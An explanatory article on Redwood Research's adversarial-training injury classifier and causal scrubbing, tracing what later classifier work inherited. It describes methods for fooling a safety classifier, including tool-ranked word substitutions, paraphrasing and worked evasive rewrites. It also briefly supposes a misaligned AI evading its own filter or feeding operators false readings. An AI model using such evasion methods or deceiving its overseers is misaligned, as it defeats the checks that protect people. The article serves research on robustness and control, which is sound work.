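# Redwood Research's injury classifier and causal scrubbing, and the methods that came after them

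## Two reliability problems, and how to tell whether a lesson was inherited

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Between 2021 and 2023 it ran two projects that it later dropped. In one, it tried to train a program that spots injuries in fiction and almost never misses one. In the other, it devised causal scrubbing, a test of whether an explanation of a neural network's inner workings is correct. Since 2023 Redwood has mainly studied AI control, meaning ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. The problems behind the two earlier projects remain, since AI companies now put similar filters around their products and people who study the insides of networks still disagree about how to check an explanation.

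In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Redwood researchers Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt date the organisation's beginning to mid-2021 and recall a technical staff of about six. In October 2021 Redwood reported ten employees, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave it $9.42 million in four grants, then $10.7 million in 2022 for 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, also lists nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022.

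Redwood Research meant its early work as practice. When it described the injury project in September 2021, it pointed to a future in which some very powerful system must never do a particular thing, such as deceive its creators. Nobody could work on that system yet, but techniques from a harmless toy version might be early steps towards the ones people would need.

### A failure that must almost never happen

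The injury project was about this question: how do you make a model avoid a rare, hard-to-define failure almost without exception?

"Hard to define" means that nobody can write the rule as code, so a person has to judge each case. People are too slow and expensive to check everything a system produces once it is in use. Redwood's labellers needed rulings even on "somebody gets hurt", such as whether vampires counted.

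A model that behaves well 99.99 per cent of the time will still fail about a hundred times in a million requests. Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. If a tester draws 100,000 cases at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The injury project led to the paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Its goal, high-stakes reliability, means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment, as opposed to doing well on average.

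The project used two kinds of model, a language model and a classifier. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Redwood had trained one early story generator on fan fiction that was nearly all about the teenage spy Alex Rider, so when a character asked the narrator's name, the model continued with "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time. A classifier sorts texts into categories. Redwood's classifier took a few lines of a story and scored how likely it was that someone was injured in the last sentence.

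The system rejects any text that scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold rejects more texts. In its 2021 public demonstration, Redwood set the threshold at 10 per cent but warned that the real chance of injury at that score was much lower, so the score need not be a true probability.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. In one of Redwood's examples, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, the story continues "It had the effect that you'd expect", and the classifier did not flag the injury. Blocking a harmless text, such as a sentence about a cook slicing bread, would be a false positive.

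How much a false positive matters depends on how the classifier is used. The classifiers that Ziegler and colleagues tested blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because the generator could produce another sentence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One filter scores an answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. A company with customers can tolerate fewer false positives, because each one means refusing somebody for no good reason. The paper presents a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals as low enough for practical use.

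Adversarial training, the remedy named in the title of Redwood's paper, means finding inputs on which a model fails, training the model on them, and repeating. For example, a contractor might describe a stabbing so indirectly that the classifier misses it. The researchers then add that passage to the training data, train again, and ask the contractor for another. In that paper, Ziegler and colleagues credit the technique to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors, who worked on image classifiers.

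### An explanation that may only sound right

Causal scrubbing dealt with a different doubt. How do you know that an explanation of a network's internals is true and not merely plausible?

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Training sets the network's behaviour, and no programmer specifies what any particular activation is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this behaviour by the computations inside the network. Their explanations are often circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, one circuit lets a small language model continue a repeated phrase, so the model predicts "Potter" after the second "Harry" in a text because "Potter" followed the first.

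Researchers check such claims by intervening in the network. Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value on another input. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", researchers can copy in one activation from a run on the same sentence about Italy and see whether the output changes to "Rome". Ablation removes a component's information, for instance by setting its output to zero, and researchers then check whether the model still outputs "Paris". Resampling ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input. This removes what the component held about France but still gives the rest of the network the kind of value it normally receives.

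Researchers can easily stop too early with these tools. On the podcast, Greenblatt describes the usual mistake, in which a researcher changes one part of the network, sees the behaviour change, and concludes that this part is how the model does it. The experiment found one mechanism, but there may be many others, and the one it found may not be the most important. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* responded to this problem. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can swap without changing the behaviour, and then makes those swaps.

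Both problems appear in an example that Ziegler and colleagues call contrived, a model that misbehaves only when a certain hash of its input begins with a long run of zeros. A tester would have great trouble producing even one such input. But someone who could read the network's weights might notice the rule and know that the model was unsafe without ever seeing it fail.

### Five kinds of evidence

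Redwood hoped that practice on toy projects would be useful later, so it matters where later researchers got their ideas. If they got them from Redwood, the projects helped as Redwood had hoped. If they developed the same ideas independently, Redwood may have been right but made little difference. The evidence comes from citations, acknowledgements, staff moves, the reuse of distinctive techniques, and the testimony of the people involved.

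A citation shows that the later researchers knew of the earlier work by the time they wrote up their own, but it seldom shows more. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop language models from helping anyone build a bomb, and they call their work "quite similar" to Redwood's paper. That is about as strong an acknowledgment as a citation gives, but it appears in an appendix on related work, next to a list of differences, and they may have noticed the resemblance only after doing the work.

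A missing citation is even weaker evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers* doesn't cite the injury paper, but it does cite Wang and colleagues, who cite the injury paper, and Redwood's later paper on AI control, so Anthropic's researchers knew of Redwood. Papers often leave out older work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of research on language processing, calls this "citational amnesia" and argues that it can't be measured directly, because judging which old work was relevant and how much of it a paper should cite takes an expert. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) treats citations as a primary way of acknowledging influence and faces the same difficulty.

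Acknowledgements show contacts that reference lists miss. Jared Kaplan, Sam Bowman, Jan Leike and Ethan Perez all read drafts of Redwood's injury paper and later co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers*, which thanks Shlegeris and Greenblatt for feedback. The lesson could easily have passed from one project to the other, but acknowledgements don't record what a reader learned from a draft or whether they remembered it three years later.

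People who change jobs take along habits that no paper records. Shauna Kravec contributed to the injury project and was also an author of a 2022 Anthropic paper on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. People who share an office can also pick up each other's habits. Redwood Research set up and ran Constellation, an office where people from several other organisations often worked, and a fellowship under Constellation's name later supported the bomb study. Greenblatt wonders, not very seriously, whether Anthropic hired the same contractors whom Redwood had taught to fool classifiers. Such evidence can't show where an idea came from, because somebody who worked at two places may have carried it from the first to the second, or may have had it before arriving at either.

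The more unusual a shared technique is, the stronger the evidence that one team got it from another. Scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared errors, because two scribes can copy the same correct word from different sources but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Similar reasoning applies to research methods. Redwood's contractors could click on a word to see possible substitutes, ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score. A later team whose tool ranked substitutes the same way would probably have got the idea from Redwood. The tool also highlighted the words that most affected the score, but sharing that feature would be weak evidence, since Ziegler and colleagues point to an earlier paper whose interface had it. Hiring people to write hard examples would be weaker evidence still. The most useful lessons are therefore the hardest to trace,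 because anyone with the same problem has a reason to find them.

The remaining option is to ask the people involved. Shlegeris asked Perez, who supervised the first stages of Anthropic's classifier work, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and reports that Perez said it had not, or not much. This answer deserves some weight because Perez was in a position to know and Shlegeris would have had more to gain from the opposite answer. But it is one person's secondhand account of a project with some forty authors, and people are not good at remembering where an idea came from. Testimony is most useful for things that no document would show, such as Shlegeris and Greenblatt's mention that Anthropic shared unpublished interpretability research with Redwood before Redwood took up the subject, so influence ran in that direction too.

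### Inheritance, common ancestry, rediscovery

The evidence can support three conclusions. Inheritance means that later researchers learned the lesson from Redwood, through its papers, its people, or an intermediary. Common ancestry means that Redwood and the later researchers both learned it from an older source. Independent rediscovery means that the later researchers learned it on their own, usually because they faced the same practical difficulty.

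In a field this small, it is easy to assume that one project took an idea from another when both took it from an earlier source. In 2018 six researchers, including Paul Christiano, proposed a contest for image classifiers in which an attacker could use any clear picture, not just a slightly altered one. Redwood's injury paper and the bomb study both relate their work to that proposal, and the bomb study calls its problem "very similar" to the contest. Christiano later proposed the injury project to Redwood, and Catherine Olsson, another of the six, became an author of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The idea of defending against every possible input could therefore have reached Anthropic without passing through Redwood.

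Rediscovery is much more common than stories of lone inventors suggest. The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries made more than once "multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until others made them again. It also quotes Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once are those that need explaining. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cites a 1922 list of nearly 150 cases and concludes that once an idea is close to what people already know, several of them are likely to have it at the same time. Many of the lessons discussed here are very close to what people already know. A company that puts a filter on a chatbot will learn that false positives annoy customers and that attackers adapt, whether or not anyone there has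 read about Redwood's injury classifier. Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence that a lesson was inherited, and a claim of inheritance needs some positive sign that the lesson was passed on.

Strictly, Merton's multiples require that the discoverers had no access to each other's work. Hardly any of the researchers covered here meet that condition, because they read one another's drafts. A more useful, looser standard is that the later group drew its conclusion from its own experiments and would have reached it without the earlier result, even if it knew of that result. Whether the group would have reached it is a judgement and can be wrong.

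A rediscovered lesson is no less valuable than an inherited one. Merton (1963) insists that the point of studying multiples, or independent discoveries of the same thing, is not to settle who was first. If two groups reached the same conclusion separately, that is better evidence for the conclusion than if one had copied the other, though it means the earlier project did not lead the later one to that conclusion. A single paper can also contain both inherited and rediscovered lessons. Its threat model may come from one predecessor and its training method from another, while its lesson about false positives comes from direct experience.

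## The injury classifier, 2021 to May 2022

When Redwood began the injury classifier project in August 2021, other researchers had already used the same method, asking people to fool text classifiers and then training the classifiers on the resulting examples. Ziegler and colleagues name one of those earlier projects as the most similar to their own. It had already reported several of Redwood's findings, but its result differed on one.

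### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, wanted a classifier for offensive messages that people could not easily fool. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), they first trained BERT, a widely used language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they trained a new classifier on them and asked the workers to fool that one too, for three rounds in all.

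Any extra training data might have helped, so the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. They compared the classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and most of what it flags is offensive. On messages from all three rounds of attack, the classifier trained on such messages scored 67.6, and the one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. But the attack-trained classifier's score on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

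The workers also changed how they wrote. About 18 per cent of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6 per cent in the first round of attacks and 1.2 per cent in the third. Instead, workers used negation, facts about the world and figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass". In a further round, they wrote their attacks as replies in a conversation, and classifiers that made good use of the earlier turns did much better.

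Dinan and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 contest in writing secure programs and its 2017 adaptation for language software. In the adaptation, one team of researchers built systems and another looked for their faults. Dinan's group added the crowdworkers and the repeated retraining.

Earlier projects had also built tools to help human attackers. In 2019 Eric Wallace and four co-authors highlighted influential words for people writing trick questions for a question-answering program, and a later project used a language model to suggest questions. The new feature in Redwood's tool was a ranked list of substitute words. Ziegler and colleagues explain that most earlier teams had picked tasks so hard for the model that people found failures without help. The injury classifier's failures, however, became scarce after the first adversarial training.

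Redwood was also aiming for higher reliability than is usual in academic research. Daniel Ziegler, who led the team, told the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that academics dislike benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum. An image classifier under attack might typically be correct 50 per cent of the time. Redwood wanted its classifier to be as close to 100 per cent reliable as possible, at least on ordinary text.

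### The setting and the task

Ziegler and colleagues consider an AI system that takes an input x and produces an output y. A function c(x, y) equals 1 if the pair is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. People can work out c for any example during training, but not for every output once the system is in use, which is why a classifier is needed.

A second function, r(x, y), scores how well the output performs the normal task, and R is the average of r over ordinary inputs. The aim is to modify the system so that it causes far fewer catastrophes, on both ordinary and unusual inputs, while R stays nearly the same. Ziegler and colleagues kept catastrophes separate from r, rather than giving them an enormous negative score, because ordinary training can already raise an average. Adversarial training then only has to deal with the rare failures.

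In the injury task, x is the prompt, three sentences from a piece of fan fiction, and y is the completion, one more sentence. A catastrophe is a completion that introduces a new injury or makes an existing one worse. Labellers had to go by the most natural reading of the text. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to have started by the end of the completion. Illness and death counted, but damage to robots and skeletons did not.

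The classifier scored the prompt and the completion together because the same sentence can be harmless after one prompt and injurious after another. In one of the contractors' examples, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a certain man, he will text her something about the weather. The completion is a text from John that predicts snow, and a reader who hadn't seen the prompt couldn't know that it reports a wound. The classifier also needed the prompt because a completion counted as injurious if it revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected.

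Redwood chose a task that no program can check. Ziegler told Filan that one reason was that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to run it an enormous number of times, which they could not do with human judges. The choice required a lot of labelling and ruled out some ways of attacking the classifier.

Redwood Research had planned the project in two steps. It would first filter the generator by rejection sampling, which means drawing completions until the classifier accepts one. Because repeated drawing is slow, it would then train a single generator to behave like the filtered system, with the classifier's score as the reward. The 2022 paper covers only the first step. Redwood's initial target for that step was a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of an injurious completion. Redwood planned to then offer a bounty to anyone who found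 such a prompt.

### Three attacks

Redwood took its prompts from about 300 gigabytes of stories from the site fanfiction.net. Injuries are rare in these stories, so the team used simple rules to find violent passages. For example, "sliced" near a word like "sword" but not near "bread" usually meant that somebody was getting hurt. GPT-Neo, a language model that Redwood had trained further on the stories, wrote a new last sentence for each passage. Contractors labelled 166,210 of these snippets for training and found injuries in about 10 per cent. They could answer "Unsure", which the team counted as an injury in training. The classifier was DeBERTa, a fairly small language model with 304 million parameters, which Redwood trained further to predict the labels.

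A person could easily fool this baseline classifier by hand. In the first attack, contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet if it scored below 5 per cent and they believed it described an injury. Seeing a score rather than only a verdict let them tell whether a change had brought them closer. Redwood collected 1,492 training examples this way. Labellers found injuries in only 46 per cent of them, so more than half of the apparent successes had not fooled the classifier.

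The contractors were free to write completions that the generator would hardly ever produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly because they expected that a powerful misaligned system might one day try to get past its own filter, and would look for any text the filter missed, however odd.

For the second attack, Redwood had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrase the hand-written examples. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier rejected and kept generating more until it had five to ten accepted ones per snippet. This produced 12,514 examples with little human effort, because people can check a snippet much faster than they can write one. Only 21 per cent of the examples contained an injury.

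In the third attack, contractors used the rewriting tool to edit a snippet that described an injury until its score fell below 5 per cent, while keeping the injury. The tool chose which words to highlight by calculating how strongly the classifier's output would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent each word. A second DeBERTa model proposed substitutes that would fit in a word's place, and the tool ranked them.

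In one recorded session, the attacker started at 3:27 p.m. with a passage about a man with binoculars who may have spotted a survivor in the rubble and expects to search "over a hundred bodies" in one building. The classifier scored it at 67 per cent. The attacker changed the binoculars to a rifle and replaced other words with the tool's suggestions, and by 3:42 the score was 6.6 per cent. Adding a clause by hand raised it to 11 per cent. Four minutes later, after more suggested changes, the score was 0.6 per cent, although the passage now mentioned "mummified rotting bodies".

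This attack gave Redwood 4,904 training examples, of which 62 per cent were injurious. Partway through, the team retrained the classifier on the examples collected so far, and the time per successful example rose from 13 minutes to 22.

Redwood informally tested the list of substitutes with one contractor, who fooled the classifier once every 20 minutes with the list and once in three and a half hours without it. Ziegler and colleagues call this a factor of ten, but one success is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the contractor's rate without the list runs from one success every 40 minutes to one in more than a hundred hours. For the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS later in 2022, they timed a group of contractors with and without the tool. Against the baseline classifier, the contractors averaged 13 minutes per success with the tool and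 20 without it. Against the final classifier, they averaged 26 minutes with it and 44 without. The tool therefore made them about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

All three attacks depended on people, at least to check the results. Redwood also tried training a language model to write adversarial examples, rewarding it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had wrongly rejected it. The model also tended to keep writing similar snippets.

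Shlegeris had described a more general obstacle in Redwood Research's 2021 project description. If you have a method for finding snippets that the classifier probably gets wrong, you could improve the classifier by running that method on every new snippet once the classifier is in use. Likewise, if a model is better at recognizing injuries than your classifier, you ought to use that model as the classifier. Filan objected that an automatic attacker adds new information, because people label the snippets it finds. Ziegler agreed that the paper had probably overstated the point, but he still thought that an attacker that starts with the same information as the classifier could not reliably beat it. That may be right, but even an unreliable attacker can help people choose which snippets to label.

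### Setting the threshold

For the final comparison, Redwood trained four classifiers: a baseline and three that added the hand-written examples, the paraphrases and the rewrites in turn. Whenever the team added adversarial examples, it removed as many ordinary ones, so every classifier learned from 166,210 snippets. Any difference between the classifiers would therefore come from the kind of data and not the amount. Dinan and colleagues' 3,000 ordinary offensive messages served the same purpose.

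Redwood wanted to give each classifier the lowest threshold that would not make the stories noticeably worse, as judged by human readers. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered completions of the same prompt and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Redwood could then calculate how often the completions that passed the filter had won, for any classifier and threshold. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that filtering made no difference to quality. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which it could be 95 per cent confident that the win rate was above 48 per cent.

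The thresholds were between 0.17 and 0.21 per cent, far below the 5 per cent that contractors had aimed for when they wrote adversarial examples for training. The laxer target produced more examples, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that these may not have resembled the failures that a strict filter would still let through.

At these settings the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. Drawing another completion mostly made up for this, because a story can continue in many ways. If the classifier accepts three quarters of the completions for a peaceful prompt, the system needs 1.33 draws on average, while a prompt about a sword fight might need dozens. Because difficult prompts account for so many of the draws, the classifiers rejected 50 to 60 per cent of all completions proposed during rejection sampling. The system stopped after 100 failed draws on a prompt, which happened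 on 4 of 5,000 prompts with the baseline classifier and on 13 with the final one.

Redwood then checked quality directly on those 5,000 prompts, and all four systems scored between 49.2 and 49.6 per cent. These scores are close to 50 per cent partly because of how the team counted ties. If the unfiltered completion would have passed the classifier anyway, the team recorded a tie without asking anyone, which happened for nearly three quarters of prompts. This implies that where the filter did matter, the filtered completion won about 47 per cent of the time, which is still a small loss.

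The loss in quality from a strict threshold may not stay small on other tasks. Shlegeris had pointed out in 2021 that under 1 per cent of random fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so a quality score averaged over random prompts mostly covers cases where avoiding injury is easy. Ziegler agreed with Filan that a strict threshold would be more of a problem on a task with few good answers, such as winning a game of Go, and guessed that it would seriously hurt performance there.

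### Estimating a failure rate near zero

To measure reliability on ordinary text, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. At least two people labelled each snippet. The labellers found injuries in 2,447, so the generator's failure rate with no filter was 2.4 per cent.

The share of accepted test snippets that contain an injury does not correctly estimate how often the filtered system produces one, because the test set has one completion per prompt, whereas the real system keeps drawing completions until one passes. On a violent prompt, the classifier may have to judge twenty completions before accepting one, and each is another chance to make a mistake.

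Suppose there are two equally common prompts, with 100 completions each. The first is a quiet scene, and the classifier accepts all 100 completions, none of which contains an injury. The second is a sword fight, and the classifier accepts only 10, one of which contains an injury. One of the 110 accepted completions is a failure, a rate of 0.9 per cent. But the real system has to produce a completion for the sword fight too, and one time in ten it will produce the one with the injury. Since it gets each prompt half the time, its true failure rate is 5 per cent.

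The correction is to give each prompt more weight the less often the classifier accepts its completions. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier accepts a random completion of prompt x. When the system stops drawing, the chance that it has stopped on an injury is the probability of a completion that is both accepted and injurious, divided by p(x). Averaging this over prompts gives the system's failure rate. In the test set, this amounts to weighting each accepted snippet by w(x) = 1/p(x):

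F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) ÷ Σ w(x), where both sums run over accepted snippets only.

In the example, the quiet scene has a weight of 1 and the sword fight a weight of 10. The denominator is 100 × 1 plus 10 × 10, or 200. The single failure contributes 10 to the numerator, and 10 ÷ 200 is 5 per cent, as it should be. Redwood didn't know p(x), so it estimated it by drawing 100 completions for a prompt and counting how many the classifier accepted.

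The text beside the formula in the paper's appendix refers to the fraction of accepted examples, and the published figures fit that reading. Read literally, the formula sums over the whole test set. The team can't have calculated it that way, because the numerator would then include all 2,447 injuries, even those the classifier had caught, and the result would be at least 2.4 per cent.

Filan asked why Redwood hadn't just labelled the output of the filtered systems. Ziegler answered that four classifiers would have needed four times as many labels. The team had also paid for the test set before it noticed that the simple fraction measured the wrong thing.

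### Results on ordinary text

The table gives the results from Ziegler and colleagues for all four classifiers, each of which includes the training data of those above it.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) | Harmless snippets blocked | Quality (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| + hand-written examples | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% | 49.6% |
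| + paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The baseline classifier cut the rate of injuries from 2.4 per cent of completions (one in 42) to about 0.003 per cent (roughly one in 33,000). Even at the top of the interval, this is a reduction of more than 300 times. The reduction came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, since the baseline had no adversarial training.

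The exact figure is much less certain than the size of the drop because it rests on only two missed snippets. The weights of all accepted snippets should add up to about 100,000, so at a rate of 0.003 per cent the two misses together weighed about 3. If the test set had included one more miss, on a prompt where the classifier accepts only one completion in a hundred, that miss would have weighed 100 and raised the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. Such misses would seldom appear in a sample of this size, but the real system would keep drawing completions until it reached them. Ziegler and colleagues warn of this and say that their intervals are probably too narrow.

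The labels are another weak point. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, or 0.39 per cent, which is about 130 times the estimated failure rate. A third person settled those cases, but an injury missed by both labellers and the classifier would count as a success. The labellers also had no "Unsure" option, because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them. Neither of the final classifier's two misses is a clear injury. In one, somebody tells Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which might mean that Logan had been hurt or only drunk. The other mentions a past life, which technically implies a death. One of the baseline's two misses, however, plainly refers to a character who has died.

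The classifiers missed too few injuries in ordinary text, two against three or two against two, to show whether adversarial training helped there. Even if it had halved the true failure rate, Redwood would have needed about a million labelled snippets to detect the difference. Higher thresholds give better evidence, because every classifier misses more injuries at them. Ziegler and colleagues tried 20 thresholds and saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers. Ziegler told Filan that the team had hoped for an improvement, but that in hindsight its absence was not very surprising.

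Redwood also found no measurable harm, whereas Dinan and colleagues' classifier lost five points on Wikipedia comments. The difference may come from how the two teams selected their models. Dinan and colleagues tuned theirs to do well on the adversarial messages, while Redwood picked the ones that missed the fewest injuries on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial text.

### Results against attackers

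For the last test, contractors spent 14 days attacking the four classifiers with the rewriting tool. Each day Redwood assigned each contractor a classifier at random, without saying which, so that differences in skill would even out. This time a rewrite succeeded only if it scored below the real filter's strict threshold. Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time per success doubled from 13 minutes against the baseline (95 per cent interval 12 to 14) to 26 minutes against the final classifier (24 to 29). In the smaller trial without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes (16 to 24) to 44 (31 to 67). The intervals do not overlap in either trial, so adversarial training clearly made the contractors' work harder.

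The team also tested the rewrites that fooled each classifier on the others. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions, while those that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Adversarial training therefore seems to have fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

The remaining failures also looked milder. A researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for how severe and how obvious the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst snippet that fooled the baseline, a character exclaims about an injured hand, "It's your only one!" In the worst that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife meets her mother and then sees her father, which implies that he is dead too. Facebook's crowdworkers had similarly switched from profanity to figures of speech. But ten snippets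 per classifier and one rater provide weak evidence, and contractors may have found indirect injuries the easiest way to earn a success.

The doubling is the firmest result that adversarial training produced, but it was shown only for these contractors, using kinds of attack that Redwood had already trained against. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed. Attackers also still succeeded, in 26 minutes instead of 13, whereas Redwood had originally aimed for a classifier that nobody could fool. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview. In September 2022, posting as dmz, he conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood had oversold them.

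## The correction of September 2022 and its lessons

Redwood announced its results in May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. It claimed that contractors using its rewriting tool could find a failure of the baseline classifier every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, and that this was about a thousand times cheaper than finding one by checking random completions. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than random checking does. Ziegler, commenting as dmz, later agreed and reported that in a direct comparison the tool made contractors about twice as fast.

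In the same discussion, Ziegler wrote that the team had made some real progress on defence, though less than on attack, and that he had hoped for more. Still, he called the classifier quite robust by the standards of machine learning. He guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, but nobody had tried this on the final classifier.

On the podcast he recorded with Greenblatt years later, Shlegeris recalled that "a bunch of people yelled at us" for making the project sound more successful than it was. He found the criticism from Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, the most helpful. Shlegeris blamed the exaggeration on pressure to look strong and competent. Redwood was competing for recruits with Anthropic, then a new company, which he felt was overselling its own work. He now thinks Redwood should have attracted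 people by being unusually accurate and honest.

On 17 September 2022, dmz wrote on the team's behalf that the announcement had been too positive and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression. The team added a note saying so at the top of the original announcement. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and it had fallen well short. Injuries still appeared in random samples, and people could still get blatant ones past the filter.

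Some readers thought the correction went too far the other way, and one commented that an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong and had given feedback on the correction, later praised Redwood for not doubling down and judged that the organization had made no similar error since.

### The follow-up experiments

Along with the correction, Ziegler reported some quick experiments the team had done after publishing the paper. One tested whether the final classifier, which had trained on thousands of tool-assisted rewrites, would score new ones above 50 per cent. It scored more than 99 per cent of them below 50 per cent, although most contained an injury. By dmz's count, 79 per cent of the rewrites used in training contained an injury. The paper gives 62 per cent, perhaps because it does not count "Unsure" answers as injuries.

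This seems to contradict the paper, in which Ziegler and colleagues report that the final classifier missed very few injuries in the same kind of rewrite. Both results can be true because the paper used the strict threshold of about 0.2 per cent. Suppose a rewrite scored 0.1 per cent before training and 2 per cent afterwards. The filter would then block it, even though the classifier still rated it as almost certainly harmless. Training had apparently raised the scores of these rewrites slightly, without enabling the classifier to recognise that they described injuries.

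The team also found a much clearer failure than the contractors usually did. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the tool to write a passage in which a man kneels beside a woman among flowers. In the completion, his eyes explode and "he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. The attack took Thomas about 40 minutes. The revised paper has a nearly identical passage in which the man's heart explodes, and reports that it took a researcher about an hour. These look like two versions of one attack, so they are better counted as one failure. But even one unambiguous death shows that the classifier had not met its original target.

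The third finding was the twofold speed-up from the tool. In the discussion of the announcement, dmz had put it at "something like 10x", without a rigorous measurement. The revised paper's timings show a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7, so the estimate shrank as the measurements improved. Ziegler guessed that the tool helps much more with blatant failures. Thomas's completion took several rounds of replacing most of the words with the best available substitutes, which would be very slow by hand. Nobody timed this, but it would fit Ziegler's earlier guess of several hours. Without the tool, Thomas would have needed about 80 minutes if it made him twice as fast, and nearly seven hours if it made him ten times as fast.

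### Five lessons

Under the label "informed speculation", dmz then gave five lessons about why the classifier had fallen short and what it might take to do better.

1. Train on the most egregious failures. Redwood had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, and the easiest way to do that was to write something that barely counted as one. In a typical rewrite, a woman says that somebody made "it" look easy yesterday, which implies that this person had slit a throat. Labellers disagreed about 10.2 per cent of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.39 per cent of ordinary snippets. A classifier trained on such cases has little reason to catch an exploding heart. Ziegler would have rewarded contractors for the worst injury they could get past the filter. In August he had also told Filan that he wished the team had defined injury narrowly and then trained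 the classifier to reject a wider range of text. The classifier could then make mistakes on borderline cases without letting a real catastrophe through.

2. Retrain often, on small batches. Redwood updated the classifier only once while it was collecting the tool-assisted rewrites for training. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it, so thousands of examples covered relatively few weaknesses. If the team had retrained after every small batch, the classifier might soon have caught the trick, and the contractors would have had to find another.

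3. Build strong attack tools. A team can't train on failures that it can't find, and surviving weak attacks says little about how robust a classifier is. Ziegler thought Redwood's tool was already strong but could be better, for example if it suggested whole phrases. The team had not tested which of the tool's features helped.

4. Beware of a classifier that learns the style of the attacks instead of the harm. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from telltale signs in the rewrites, which might include the stilted wording that the suggested substitutes often produced. A classifier that relied on such signs would do better against the same contractors and no better against anyone else. Frequent retraining should help here too. Once the classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, only examples that look like ordinary text can fool it, and it can't learn to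 catch those from their style. Ziegler expected this problem to continue all the way to transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly.

5. Choose catastrophes that require competence. The injury classifier could fail simply because it did not understand a passage. Ziegler called this a failure of capability. Even a model doing its best would make such mistakes, and a bigger model would make fewer of them without teaching anyone much about alignment. In a failure of intent, the system is able to avoid the harm and causes it anyway. For example, an AI might hack the data centre it runs in and feed false readings to the operators. To get closer to this case, Ziegler proposed counting only injuries that the completion describes vividly, and training the generator itself instead of a filter. A generator too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail,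 and one that could describe an injury should be able to learn not to.

The fifth lesson is also an argument for optimism. If a catastrophe takes skill and deliberate effort, a capable system can avoid it by not trying to cause it, so Ziegler expected avoidance to be easy for a system with "the right incentives". A commenter asked what those incentives would be and got no answer. The question is fair, since giving a system the right incentives is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

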